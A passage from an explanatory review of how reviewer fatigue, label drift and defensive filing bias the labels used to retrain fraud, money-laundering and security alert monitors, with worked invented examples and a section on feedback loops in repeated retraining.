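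Later work has mostly reproduced this finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches with targets in 1–30% of trials to searches with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "absent" by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

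The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which is a possible sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use. Most low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of trials, and few went below 1%, so applying the results to a queue where only 0.01% of items are true attacks requires a large extrapolation.

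The shift was also larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think people learn not to expect a target after many correct "absent" answers. In a road-hazard experiment by Song and Wolfe, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and accepted more borderline cases into a category as it became rarer. An investigator who phones cardholders and hears "yes, that was me" all day gets something like trial-by-trial feedback, while a security analyst may never learn whether a dismissed alert was an attack. If these results carry over to such jobs, investigators and analysts could make different errors even at the same base rate.

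Researchers have had limited success in reducing the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, but they also raised false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, but prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

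### Lapses of attention

Declining vigilance is a separate explanation for missing rare targets. Classic vigilance experiments used brief signals, so anyone who looked away missed them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work, the image stays visible until the expert moves on. A security alert also stays visible, so an analyst whose attention wanders can still reread it.

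Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. For *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they had 60 volunteers search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and tracked when the volunteers' minds wandered.

This explanation doesn't fit well with the finding that sensitivity hardly changes. Suppose a reviewer normally confirms 84% of harmful alerts and 16% of benign ones, but dismisses 30% of all alerts without looking. The confirmation rates drop to 59% and 11%. By the formulas above, the criterion shifts towards "benign" by half a standard deviation, but sensitivity also falls from 2 to about 1.4. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall on average, though their results don't rule one out in particular tasks.

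An operator who wants better labels might reduce lapses with breaks and shorter shifts, but a well-rested reviewer who expects almost every alert to be false would still need strong evidence to confirm one.

### Clinicians and repeated alerts

Electronic health records warn clinicians about drug interactions and remind them of overdue tests, and clinicians override most of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined why, using three and a half years of data from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The data included about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

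The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits had no detectable effect. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a hidden factor, such as having patients on many medicines, explains this result.

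They also tested whether clinicians get used to an alert over time. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule habituation out, and an earlier study of alerts for recruiting patients into clinical trials did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

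Learned distrust fits these results better than overwork. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be probability matching, which means acting on an alarm about as often as it is right. If an alarm is right 2% of the time, they would act on it about 2% of the time. But the study was observational, and the researchers didn't check which overrides were correct. A doctor who repeatedly dismisses the same reminder may have had a good reason to dismiss it the first time.

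Repeated alerts also create a problem for training data. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its later repeats. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%. A monitor trained on such decisions would count each override as separate evidence that the alert is useless, even if the clinician thought about the alert only once.

### Security analysts

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven security operations centers. Fourteen of the survey respondents agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and the paper attributes most of it to benign triggers.

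Interviewees trusted rules they had written themselves for the network they were protecting, but said they had little respect for alarms that came without a reason. One analyst described alarms so vague that nobody could confirm whether anything bad had happened. Because this distrust depends on the type of alarm, wrong "benign" labels would concentrate in the categories the tool explains worst.

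Pressure from customers can instead lead analysts to report too much. Analysts at SOCs that monitor other companies' networks for a fee told the researchers that they report almost anything suspicious because they fear fines or looking incompetent. Such verdicts would label benign activity as harmful in the training data. An operator therefore cannot assume that overload always produces the same error.

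Unlike Alahmadi and colleagues, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) measured how often analysts were right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, they showed twelve SOC employees real alarms from the employees' own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. The 83% figure is a rough estimate because only twelve people took part, and it doesn't separate missed attacks from false confirmations.

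Applying these findings to fraud and money-laundering investigators is an argument by analogy. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, for example, measured the accuracy of their fraud classifier but not that of the investigators. The analogy is weaker for fraud investigators, because a cardholder can tell them whether a payment was genuine. Fatigue may therefore affect which cardholders they call more than how they label the payments afterwards. A money-laundering analyst has to judge from the records, much as a security analyst does.

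### Deference to the monitor's score

Reviewers who are short of time can rely on the monitor's score instead of judging alerts themselves. Ndichu and colleagues list over-reliance on severity scores among the ways analysts cope with too many alerts, along with skimming by severity and blanket suppression rules. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they used the severity rating when processing alerts, though 58% said they used their knowledge of normal network activity. Severity scores harm verdicts when reviewers substitute them for their own judgment, but not when reviewers use them only to decide what to read first.

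Suppose that 30% of the alerts in some group are harmful but the monitor rates them all as very dangerous. If reviewers investigate half of them properly and confirm the other half as harmful because of the high score, the recorded rate of harm is 65%. If the monitor had rated the same alerts as safe and reviewers had dismissed half because of the low score, the recorded rate would be 15%. In both cases the labels are biased towards the monitor's prediction. Retraining then only partly corrects the monitor's mistake, and the operator may take the agreement between scores and verdicts as proof that the monitor works well.

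### Cutting the number of alerts

Organisations often respond to alert fatigue by showing reviewers fewer alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if the pharmacists paid no more attention than before. For example, if they had been overriding 930 of every 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%.

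Other evidence on volume is mixed. Ancker and colleagues also cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. In another study they describe, expert reviewers judged which overrides of drug alerts were inappropriate, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This finding supports removing non-critical alerts more directly than a change in the override rate does.

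Signal detection theory also predicts a benefit from cutting alerts. In the invented queue of 90 harmful and 4,000 benign alerts, the reviewer who gave misses and false alarms equal weight confirmed 17 of the harmful ones. Suppose the operator cuts 3,000 benign alerts and, without knowing it, 10 harmful ones of a new kind. The remaining alerts are now 7.4% harmful, so the same reviewer lowers the threshold for calling an alert harmful and confirms about 32 of the remaining 80. The training data gains 15 correct "harmful" labels. But the reviewer would have confirmed about 2 of the 10 harmful alerts that were cut, and those two labels might have been the only sign of the new attack.

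Designers of alert filters usually try to limit such losses. Ndichu and colleagues describe the goal as hiding as many alerts as possible while keeping the share of malicious alerts hidden within a set limit, typically below 2% in production. The operator cannot check whether a filter meets this limit without labels for the hidden alerts. As with recall, a filter could meet the limit while hiding every instance of a rare new attack.

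In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues cite an enterprise system that cut false positives by 53% and another, DeepCASE, that cut analysts' workload by about 90%. DeepCASE groups similar sequences of events and has analysts label each group, which saves time but applies any mistaken label to every sequence in the group. Only 9 of the survey's 87 core studies used real SOC alert data or a live deployment, and the study reporting the 53% reduction included no follow-up over time.

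Alahmadi and colleagues recommend feeding analysts' verdicts back into the models, including verdicts on benign triggers, so that a tool can learn what is normal for a particular organisation. Ndichu and colleagues also see value in this, but warn of "suppression drift" and of blind spots that attackers control. They don't define the drift formally, but it can happen when each round of dismissals justifies hiding a few more alarms. An attacker could speed this up by repeatedly triggering a harmless version of an alarm until the system suppresses it, then using the same route for a real attack. Ndichu and colleagues call for an auditable record of how verdicts change the detectors. They also point out that the labels analysts produce when fatigued may contain the biases that a learning method is supposed to correct.

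One of Alahmadi's interviewees had a customer that sold a table with "drop" in its name. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so each sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands through a web form. Analysts would be right to dismiss all of these alarms. But the SOC had to keep the rule, because without it they would also miss real injection attacks.

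Removing duplicates loses fewer labels than removing a whole type of alert. Ancker and colleagues suggest showing clinicians fewer repeats of a reminder for the same patient. A SOC could similarly group the 1,069 login alerts from the hijacked server into one case. The analyst would then make one decision instead of 1,069 and still give a verdict on the attack.

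## How the meaning of a review decision shifts

Even an attentive reviewer with plenty of time may label a case differently from how a colleague labelled a similar one a year earlier. The organisation may have changed its rules on what to report, or the reviewer may have come to see borderline cases differently. This is called label drift. A monitor retrained on several years of such decisions learns from a mixture of standards, usually with no record of when each one applied.

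### Label drift and three similar changes

Write $x$ for the recorded features of a case, $y$ for the truth and $\tilde y$ for the recorded label. The probability of seeing all three together splits into three factors:

$$P(x, y, \tilde y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,P(\tilde y\mid x, y).$$

A change in case mix alters $P(x)$. If a card company takes over a rival's travel cards, it will see many more foreign hotel bookings, though each kind of payment is as likely to be fraudulent as before. A change in behaviour alters $P(y\mid x)$. When thieves who used to buy electronics switch to gift cards, a gift-card purchase becomes more suspicious and an electronics purchase less so. The base rate, $P(y=1)$, can also rise without any new behaviour. After a large data breach, thieves may have twice as many stolen cards and use them as they used the old ones.

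Label drift changes only the last factor. Suppose a teenager buys a game with a parent's card without asking, and the parent disputes the charge. One year the card company labels such payments fraudulent. The next year it decides they are family disputes and labels them genuine, though the payments, the teenagers and the parents have not changed.

These changes are easy to confuse because any of them can lower the share of alerts that investigators confirm, but they call for different responses. After a change in behaviour, the old labels still describe the old scheme correctly, and the operator needs new ones for the new scheme. After label drift, the operator has to correct the old labels or stop using them. One way to check for drift is to give today's investigators a sample of old cases, without the original verdicts or anything learned since, so that hindsight isn't mistaken for drift.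 If they confirm fewer cases than their predecessors did, the standard has probably become stricter.

### From alert to report

Label drift is hardest to notice when nobody ever learns whether the labels were correct, as is usual in money-laundering monitoring. Banks monitor transactions for signs that someone is disguising the proceeds of crime, and they must report suspicious ones to the authorities. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works at DNB, Norway's largest bank. Suppose a café owner deposits unusually large amounts of cash for two weeks and then transfers most of the money abroad.

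DNB runs all customer transactions through a set of rules, and one of them raises an alert about the transfer. An employee makes a quick manual check and may close the alert if the café stands beside a festival site and the owner is paying a foreign supplier. Otherwise the bank opens a case on the owner and any related parties, and it may merge several alerts about the same person into that case. An experienced inspector then investigates and decides whether to report the case to Økokrim, the Norwegian authority for economic crime. The inspector can draw on background information and experience that the bank cannot easily turn into numbers.

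The bank doesn't warn a customer whom it reports. The café owner can carry on as usual unless the authorities step in, and the bank may report the same person several times. Jullum and colleagues note that a bank rarely finds out whether a suspect was guilty. Its records therefore contain four outcomes, none of which amounts to "laundering" or "innocent":

| Recorded outcome | What happened | How the truth may differ |
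|---|---|---|
| No alert | No rule matched the transaction | The customer is laundering money in a way that no rule covers |
| Alert closed | A quick check found a plausible explanation | The explanation was a cover story |
| Case closed | An inspector investigated and decided not to report | The inspector lacked evidence held by another bank |
| Reported | An inspector found the activity suspicious enough | The customer has an honest but unusual business |

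The authorities' later decisions don't settle the matter either. *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, published in July 2024 by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, cites figures from Germany's financial intelligence unit, which receives such reports. In 2022 the unit said it had forwarded 15.3% of 337,186 reports to law enforcement. According to the feedback it received, 95% of the resulting cases closed without prosecution. Many of the people reported were presumably innocent, but prosecutors also drop cases when the evidence is thin or the money has left the country.

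This makes it hard to give a false-alert rate for money-laundering monitors. Reite, Karlsen and Westgaard (2024), in *Improving client risk classification with machine learning*, call current systems notorious for flagging many false positives. A bank can easily count the alerts it closed without a report. To turn that count into a false-alert rate, it would have to assume that every closed alert involved innocent activity and every reported one involved money laundering.

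### Which cases to train on

For a bank that wants to train a monitor on these outcomes, the reported transactions are the obvious positive examples, but there is more choice about the negative ones. Jullum and colleagues say that most earlier work took negative examples only from ordinary customers, on the reasonable ground that a randomly chosen transaction is almost never suspicious. That work left out the alerts that inspectors had examined and dismissed, which some banks may not even store.

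To test whether this matters, the researchers used DNB data from April 2014 to December 2016. They trained on the period up to the end of June 2016 and tested on the remaining six months:

| Outcome | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Normal transaction, no alert | 13,782 | 2,410 |
| Alert closed | 12,746 | 2,186 |
| Case closed | 1,036 | 224 |
| Reported | 603 | 147 |

The normal transactions were a random sample, sized to match the number of closed alerts and cases. The model was XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It estimated the probability that the bank would report a transaction. The researchers trained versions with different kinds of negative example, kept the training sets the same size, and scored all versions on the same test data.

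| Negative examples in training | AUC, all test data | AUC, alerts only | Share of test data to check to find 95% of reported transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal transactions and dismissed alerts | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% |
| Normal transactions only | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% |
| Dismissed alerts only | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% |

Leaving dismissed alerts (which here include closed cases) out of the training data did the most damage to the ranking. A model trained only on normal and reported transactions learns that anything resembling an alert is likely to end in a report. The mean squared error of its predicted probabilities was 0.340, compared with 0.025 for the model trained on everything. Leaving out normal transactions made hardly any difference among alerts but hurt performance on the full test data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' card-fraud classifier had the same weakness when trained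 only on investigators' labels.

The full model could also have reduced DNB's workload. The researchers calculated that inspectors following its ranking would have found 95% of the reported transactions after examining 36% fewer transactions than under the existing rules. The exact saving might differ in practice because normal transactions made up about half the test data, a far smaller share than in a bank's real traffic. The researchers had also thinned the data, for example by keeping only one alerted transaction per case, so the 147 reports among 2,557 alerted transactions don't measure the share of DNB's alerts that ended in a report.

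All these results measure how well a model predicts the bank's own decisions. If an inspector had wrongly cleared a launderer, a model that ranked him highly would score worse. Every reported transaction had first triggered one of DNB's rules, so a model could not score better by finding a scheme that the rules missed. Jullum and colleagues defend predicting the bank's decisions on legal grounds. A Norwegian bank must decide which transactions are suspicious, and whether a court later convicts anyone is in principle not its concern. That is a good argument for using the model to sort a queue of alerts, but not a reason to expect it to find laundering that inspectors would have dismissed.

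DNB's past decisions also entered the model as inputs. Of the 1,767 variables that the researchers prepared, 18 summarised earlier alerts, cases and reports involving the sender or receiver. A mistaken dismissal could therefore affect a later score both as a training label and as part of the customer's history. The researchers didn't measure the effect of these variables separately.

### When banks change what they report

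Reports are a stable target only if inspectors keep applying the same standard, and the Wolfsberg Group says in its 2024 statement that they haven't. Banks report potentially suspicious activity whenever a known warning sign appears and they cannot fully verify that the transactions are legitimate. This practice protects them from penalties for failing to report, and the group says it has gradually lowered the threshold for filing. The group calls such filings "defensive" and doubts that they help the police much.

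Suppose a bank investigates 100 similar cases every year, and 10 of them are laundering, so the true risk is always 10%. At first the bank's inspectors report 15 of the cases, including 8 of the 10 that are laundering. Some years later they report 45, including 9 of the 10. A monitor trained on the early decisions would estimate the risk at 15%, and one trained on the later decisions would estimate it at 45%. Training on equal numbers of cases from both periods would give an estimate of 30%.

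In this example, the share of cases that end in a report has tripled, although the monitor hasn't improved. The Wolfsberg Group lists the ratio of alerts to reports among the measures banks use to judge their monitoring, so a manager would probably see the change as good news.

The standard can also move the other way. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (August 2025), the Wolfsberg Group's banks say that activity they once considered suspicious may no longer count as such, because newer systems draw on more information about the customer. An unexplained payment to a foreign company may look ordinary once the bank can see the contract behind it. The first statement also mentions that some local authorities don't require another report on a known risk unless the bank finds materially new evidence. Under such rules, if a customer keeps doing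 what the bank has already reported, the first review could be labeled "reported" and later ones "closed".

The second statement recommends that banks go back over their old reports, rate their quality and use the ratings when they train and test new models. According to the first statement, direct feedback from the authorities would be the best guide, but it is often missing or covers the whole industry at once. Banks would then have to judge quality by signs such as how complex the investigation was or whether it uncovered a network of accounts. The first statement also suggests training on cases that didn't start with the automated monitor, such as those opened by hand or prompted by a police request for records. Like a cardholder's dispute, these cases can reveal activity that the monitor scored as safe.

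Re-rating old reports by one standard would deal with part of the drift. It wouldn't correct the cases that inspectors wrongly closed unless the bank re-examined those too. The new standard would also be biased, because the group wants banks to concentrate on activity that is useful to the police and matches national priorities, and a new scheme may score badly on both counts until somebody recognises it. The group's members would save money if supervisors accepted fewer reports, so its claim that many reports have little value warrants some caution. It does recommend regular tests of any monitoring that a bank has scaled back, and it warns that every model deteriorates unless the bank retrains and recalibrates it.

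### Reviewers whose categories widen

A bank can write down a change of policy, but reviewers can also change their standard without knowing it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group, this share then fell in steps to 6%, and by the end these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant share didn't change.

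In four further experiments, the researchers tried to make the effect go away. It persisted when they warned people that blue dots would become rarer, when they told people to stay consistent and offered a bonus for it, and when the share of blue dots fell suddenly instead of gradually. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and people became stricter about what they called blue. The original effect also appeared in a sixth experiment, which used threatening faces.

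The seventh study is the closest to reviewing alerts. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics board and to approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. A separate group had already rated how ethical each proposal was. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. If money-laundering inspectors behave like this, they will report more borderline customers as real suspects become rarer in their queue.

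This conflicts with the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback explains the difference. They had people judge whether dots were blue or purple, once with feedback after every answer and once without, while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Among the 51 people whose results they analysed, the category of blue narrowed with feedback and widened without it. People's ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same in both conditions.

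Lyu and colleagues suggest that people notice different things depending on whether they get feedback. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often. Without it, they notice only that they keep answering "not blue", so they may suspect that they have become too strict and try to compensate. With feedback, people even missed some of the bluest dots, not only borderline ones.

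In a second experiment, 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, and the category widened without feedback only among those who did the no-feedback condition first. Those who started with feedback kept their strict standard after it stopped. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint examiners who missed more matches when matches were rare and they got feedback. Without feedback, the examiners neither missed more matches nor widened the category when matches were rare.

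Money-laundering inspectors seldom learn how a case turned out, so their category is more likely to widen than that of fraud investigators, who get quick feedback from cardholders. But real harm is usually much rarer than 6% or 10% of cases, and an inspector may get some feedback weeks later from a supervisor or the police. Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of delayed or partial feedback are unknown. A widening category would leave the same traces in a bank's records as defensive filing, so one can't tell from a rise in reports which of the two caused it.

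Retraining the monitor may change the standard that reviewers apply. If a new monitor removes many false alerts, harmful cases make up a larger share of the queue. The experiment with increasingly common blue dots suggests that reviewers who get no feedback will then dismiss borderline cases that they would have confirmed as harmful a month before. An operator who compared the two months might wrongly conclude that the borderline cases had become safer. This remains a prediction, because nobody in these experiments worked with a monitor that learned from their answers.

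### Criteria that take shape during review

People in the dot experiments had a fixed question to answer, but reviewers of something new often have to work out the question as they go. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened with EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for language model output. EvalGen suggests criteria in plain English and writes several possible checks for each one, some as program code and some as instructions for another language model. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen then keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

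Nine people who built language-model products professionally tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to judge how well a model had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Users needed criteria to mark the outputs, but as they marked, they redefined some criteria and added or dropped others, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Several realised that they had to go back and change earlier marks. One user who started by marking outputs found rules that were missing from the model's instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said afterwards that the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

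The study was small, and its users were judging how well a model had extracted information from tweets, not whether anything was harmful. It relied on observation and interviews, so it doesn't show how often such changes occur in an ordinary review team. Still, the process it describes is likely whenever a new kind of case arrives. Suppose criminals begin to pay students for the use of their bank accounts. An inspector who sees the first such account may find nothing odd about a student who receives a few transfers and withdraws the money. By the thirtieth, the inspector recognises the pattern and reports it. The later standard is better in this case, but the first 29 accounts stay in the training data as "closed" unless somebody remembers to change their labels, so the earliest labels for a new kind of behaviour are often the least reliable.

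The users Shankar and colleagues studied could at least review and revise their marks. They also gave a single mark for the whole output, and three of them found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind at once. A bank's "closed" label similarly reduces an investigation to one word. It can stand for a convincing explanation or a missing document, and a model trained on the label alone treats the two alike. A user who approves an AI agent's action may also be consenting to it rather than judging it harmless.

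### When mistakes fall unevenly

Defensive filing, widening categories and late recognition all change how often reviewers give the wrong label. Let $\rho_1(x)$ be the share of harmful cases of kind $x$ that reviewers label benign, and $\rho_0(x)$ the share of benign cases of that kind that they label harmful. Even if reviewers examine every case, a model trained on their labels learns

$$P(\tilde y=1\mid x)=\bigl(1-\rho_1(x)\bigr)P(y=1\mid x)+\rho_0(x)\bigl(1-P(y=1\mid x)\bigr).$$

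The first term counts the harmful cases that reviewers recognise, and the second counts the benign ones that they wrongly confirm.

If both error rates are the same for every kind of case, the formula becomes

$$P(\tilde y=1\mid x)=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,P(y=1\mid x).$$

As long as the error rates $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ sum to less than 1, a riskier kind of case still gets a higher value, as it does when every harmful case is equally likely to get a label. An operator who knows both rates can recover the true values.

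The order can fail when error rates differ between kinds of case. In the following invented example, reviewers see every case and never confirm a benign one:

| Kind of case | Truly harmful | Harmful cases dismissed | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 60% | 70% | 18% |
| Familiar | 30% | 10% | 27% |

The novel kind is harmful in 60% of cases, twice the rate of the familiar kind. But reviewers recognise only 30% of the harmful novel cases, compared with 90% of the harmful familiar ones, so they label 18% of all novel cases and 27% of all familiar cases as harmful. A monitor trained on these labels would wrongly rank the familiar kind as more dangerous. If the other figures stay the same, this happens whenever reviewers dismiss more than 55% of the harmful novel cases.

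Defensive filing can widen the gap between the risks the monitor learns for familiar and novel activity. Banks file defensively when they see a known warning sign, so the extra reports are likely to concern familiar kinds of activity. If inspectors also reported 40% of the benign familiar cases, the monitor would learn a risk of 55% for familiar activity and still 18% for novel activity.

An average error rate is not enough to correct the labels. Suppose reviewers see 900 familiar cases, of which 270 are harmful, and 100 novel cases, of which 60 are harmful. They dismiss 27 of the harmful familiar cases and 42 of the harmful novel ones, or 21% of all harmful cases. Based on their decisions, 27% of familiar cases and 18% of novel cases would appear harmful. If an operator adjusted for the 21% error rate, these estimates would rise to 34% and 23%, so novel cases would still appear to be harmful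 less often, when in fact they are harmful twice as often. The operator would need a separate error rate for the novel cases, and would first have to know that they were a separate kind.

Old labels can also keep the model's risk ranking wrong after reviewers improve. Suppose reviewers saw 900 cases of the novel kind before they learned to recognise it and 100 afterwards, and that they now dismiss only 10% of the harmful ones. In the new labels, 54% of cases are marked harmful, close to the true 60%. But a model trained on all 1,000 cases with equal weight estimates the risk at about 22%, which still ranks the novel kind below the familiar one.

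## How errors build up over repeated retraining

A wrong label in one round of retraining can affect the labels in later rounds. Whether the error fades or grows depends mainly on how many harmful cases of a given kind the reviewers confirm and on how far the monitor generalises from them.

### A model with two kinds of harm

An invented model shows both outcomes. Suppose a monitor flags a share $r_t$ of the cases of some harmful type in round $t$. Reviewers confirm a share $h$ of those alerts, and the operator labels everything else benign, including the cases that the monitor didn't flag. A share $r_t h$ of the type then has the label "harmful", and the next monitor flags

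$$r_{t+1} = \min(1,\; c\, r_t\, h).$$

Here $c$ measures how far the learner generalizes from labelled examples. If $c=1.6$, the new monitor flags 16 cases for every 10 that reviewers confirmed, because it also flags some cases that resemble the confirmed ones. Recall for the type shrinks every round if $c\,h$ is below 1, and grows until it reaches 100% if $c\,h$ is above 1. With $c=1.6$, reviewers need to confirm 62.5% of the harmful alerts ($h=0.625$) to keep recall steady.

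Suppose that each round brings 1,000 cases of a familiar scheme and 100 of a novel one. The monitor flags 80% of the familiar cases at first, and reviewers confirm 90% of those alerts. It flags only 40% of the novel cases, those that look like older fraud, and reviewers confirm half of them. The product $c\,h$ is therefore 1.44 for the familiar scheme and 0.8 for the novel one.

| Retraining rounds | Familiar recall | Novel recall | Overall recall | Novel cases confirmed |
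|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 76% | 20 |
| 1 | 100% | 32% | 94% | 16 |
| 2 | 100% | 26% | 93% | 13 |
| 3 | 100% | 20% | 93% | 10 |
| 4 | 100% | 16% | 92% | 8 |
| 5 | 100% | 13% | 92% | 7 |

Over five rounds, overall recall rises from 76% to 92% while novel recall falls by two thirds. The operator sees only the confirmed cases, not recall, and these rise from 740 to 907 per round. Fewer of them involve the novel scheme each round, so it seems to be dying out, though the actual number of novel cases has not changed. Novel recall halves about every three rounds, so an operator who retrains daily would lose as much novel recall in a week as one who retrains monthly would in several months.

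*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports a similar pattern in image recognition, where a classifier labelled some of its own future training data. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs kept growing. Its overall accuracy still improved, because the training set grew from 50,000 pictures to 500,000. Nobody reviewed the labels, so the experiment supports only the general point that a bias can grow while average performance improves.

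### Assumptions that change the result

Several of the model's assumptions may not hold for a real monitor. The next table shows the effect of changing one at a time and keeping the rest.

| Change to the model | Novel recall after five rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Operator trains on labels from all past rounds | 25% |
| Victims report 10% of novel cases, whether flagged or not | 54% |
| Reviewers confirm 70% of novel alerts instead of 50% | 70% |
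| Operator leaves unreviewed cases out of the training data | 80% |
| Monitor flags no novel cases at the start | 0% |

Keeping old labels only slows the decline, while reports from victims reverse it. A reporting rate of about 6% would be enough to hold recall on novel cases at 40%. Leaving out unreviewed cases also works, but only if the novel cases the monitor missed look like the ones it flagged.

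The share of novel alerts that reviewers confirm can also change between rounds. If reviewers miss more harmful cases as those cases become rarer, novel recall will fall faster than in the model. Recall can recover slowly if reviewers learn to recognise the new scheme. For example, if they began to confirm 70% of novel alerts after the fifth round, recall would take ten more rounds to return to 40%. The value of $c$ is also uncertain. A real learner might gain nothing from seven novel examples among 900 familiar ones, and recall would then drop to zero sooner.

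When reviewers are accurate, feedback can help substantially. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, studied a factory inspection system that stores features of normal products and flags products that differ from them. If a person marks a flagged product as normal, the system adds its features to the store. When the system started with only ten normal samples per product category, these corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector with full training data. They significantly improved detection in 12 of 15 categories and harmed it in none.

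For detectors that already had plenty of training data, the same corrections had no effect or did harm in six categories. Adding only unfamiliar features removed most of this harm. Abbas and colleagues took all the "human" answers from the true labels, so the experiment had no reviewer errors. A real inspector who mistakenly marked a defect as normal would add its features to the store, which could hide similar defects later.

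### Data that depend on the model

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of models that change the data they are later trained on. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. They also list fraud detection as an application, because fraudsters adapt to whatever system a bank uses.

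Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that follows its deployment. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on a data point $z$, repeated retraining chooses

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Each new model is the one that performs best on the data the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

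Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, measures this movement. The constant $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges if the data change little enough with the model and the loss has a sharp enough minimum to keep this ratio below 1. If the ratio is 0.5, at most about 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

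Retraining may never settle if the data change too much in response to each new monitor. Suppose thieves buy gift cards only when the monitor doesn't flag them. When one monitor misses this fraud, the next is trained to flag it. The thieves then switch to something else, so the monitor after that is trained on data in which gift cards look safe and stops flagging them. The proof also requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, which large neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by making the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights.

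Retraining can converge to a bad model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In a simple version of their example, $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, every data point equals $z=0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$. Each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so it converges to 0. But a deployed model's actual loss is $-\theta^2/4$, which is highest at 0. An operator who started at $\theta=1$, where this loss is lowest, would get a worse model with every round, even though each new model minimized the loss on the data it was trained on.

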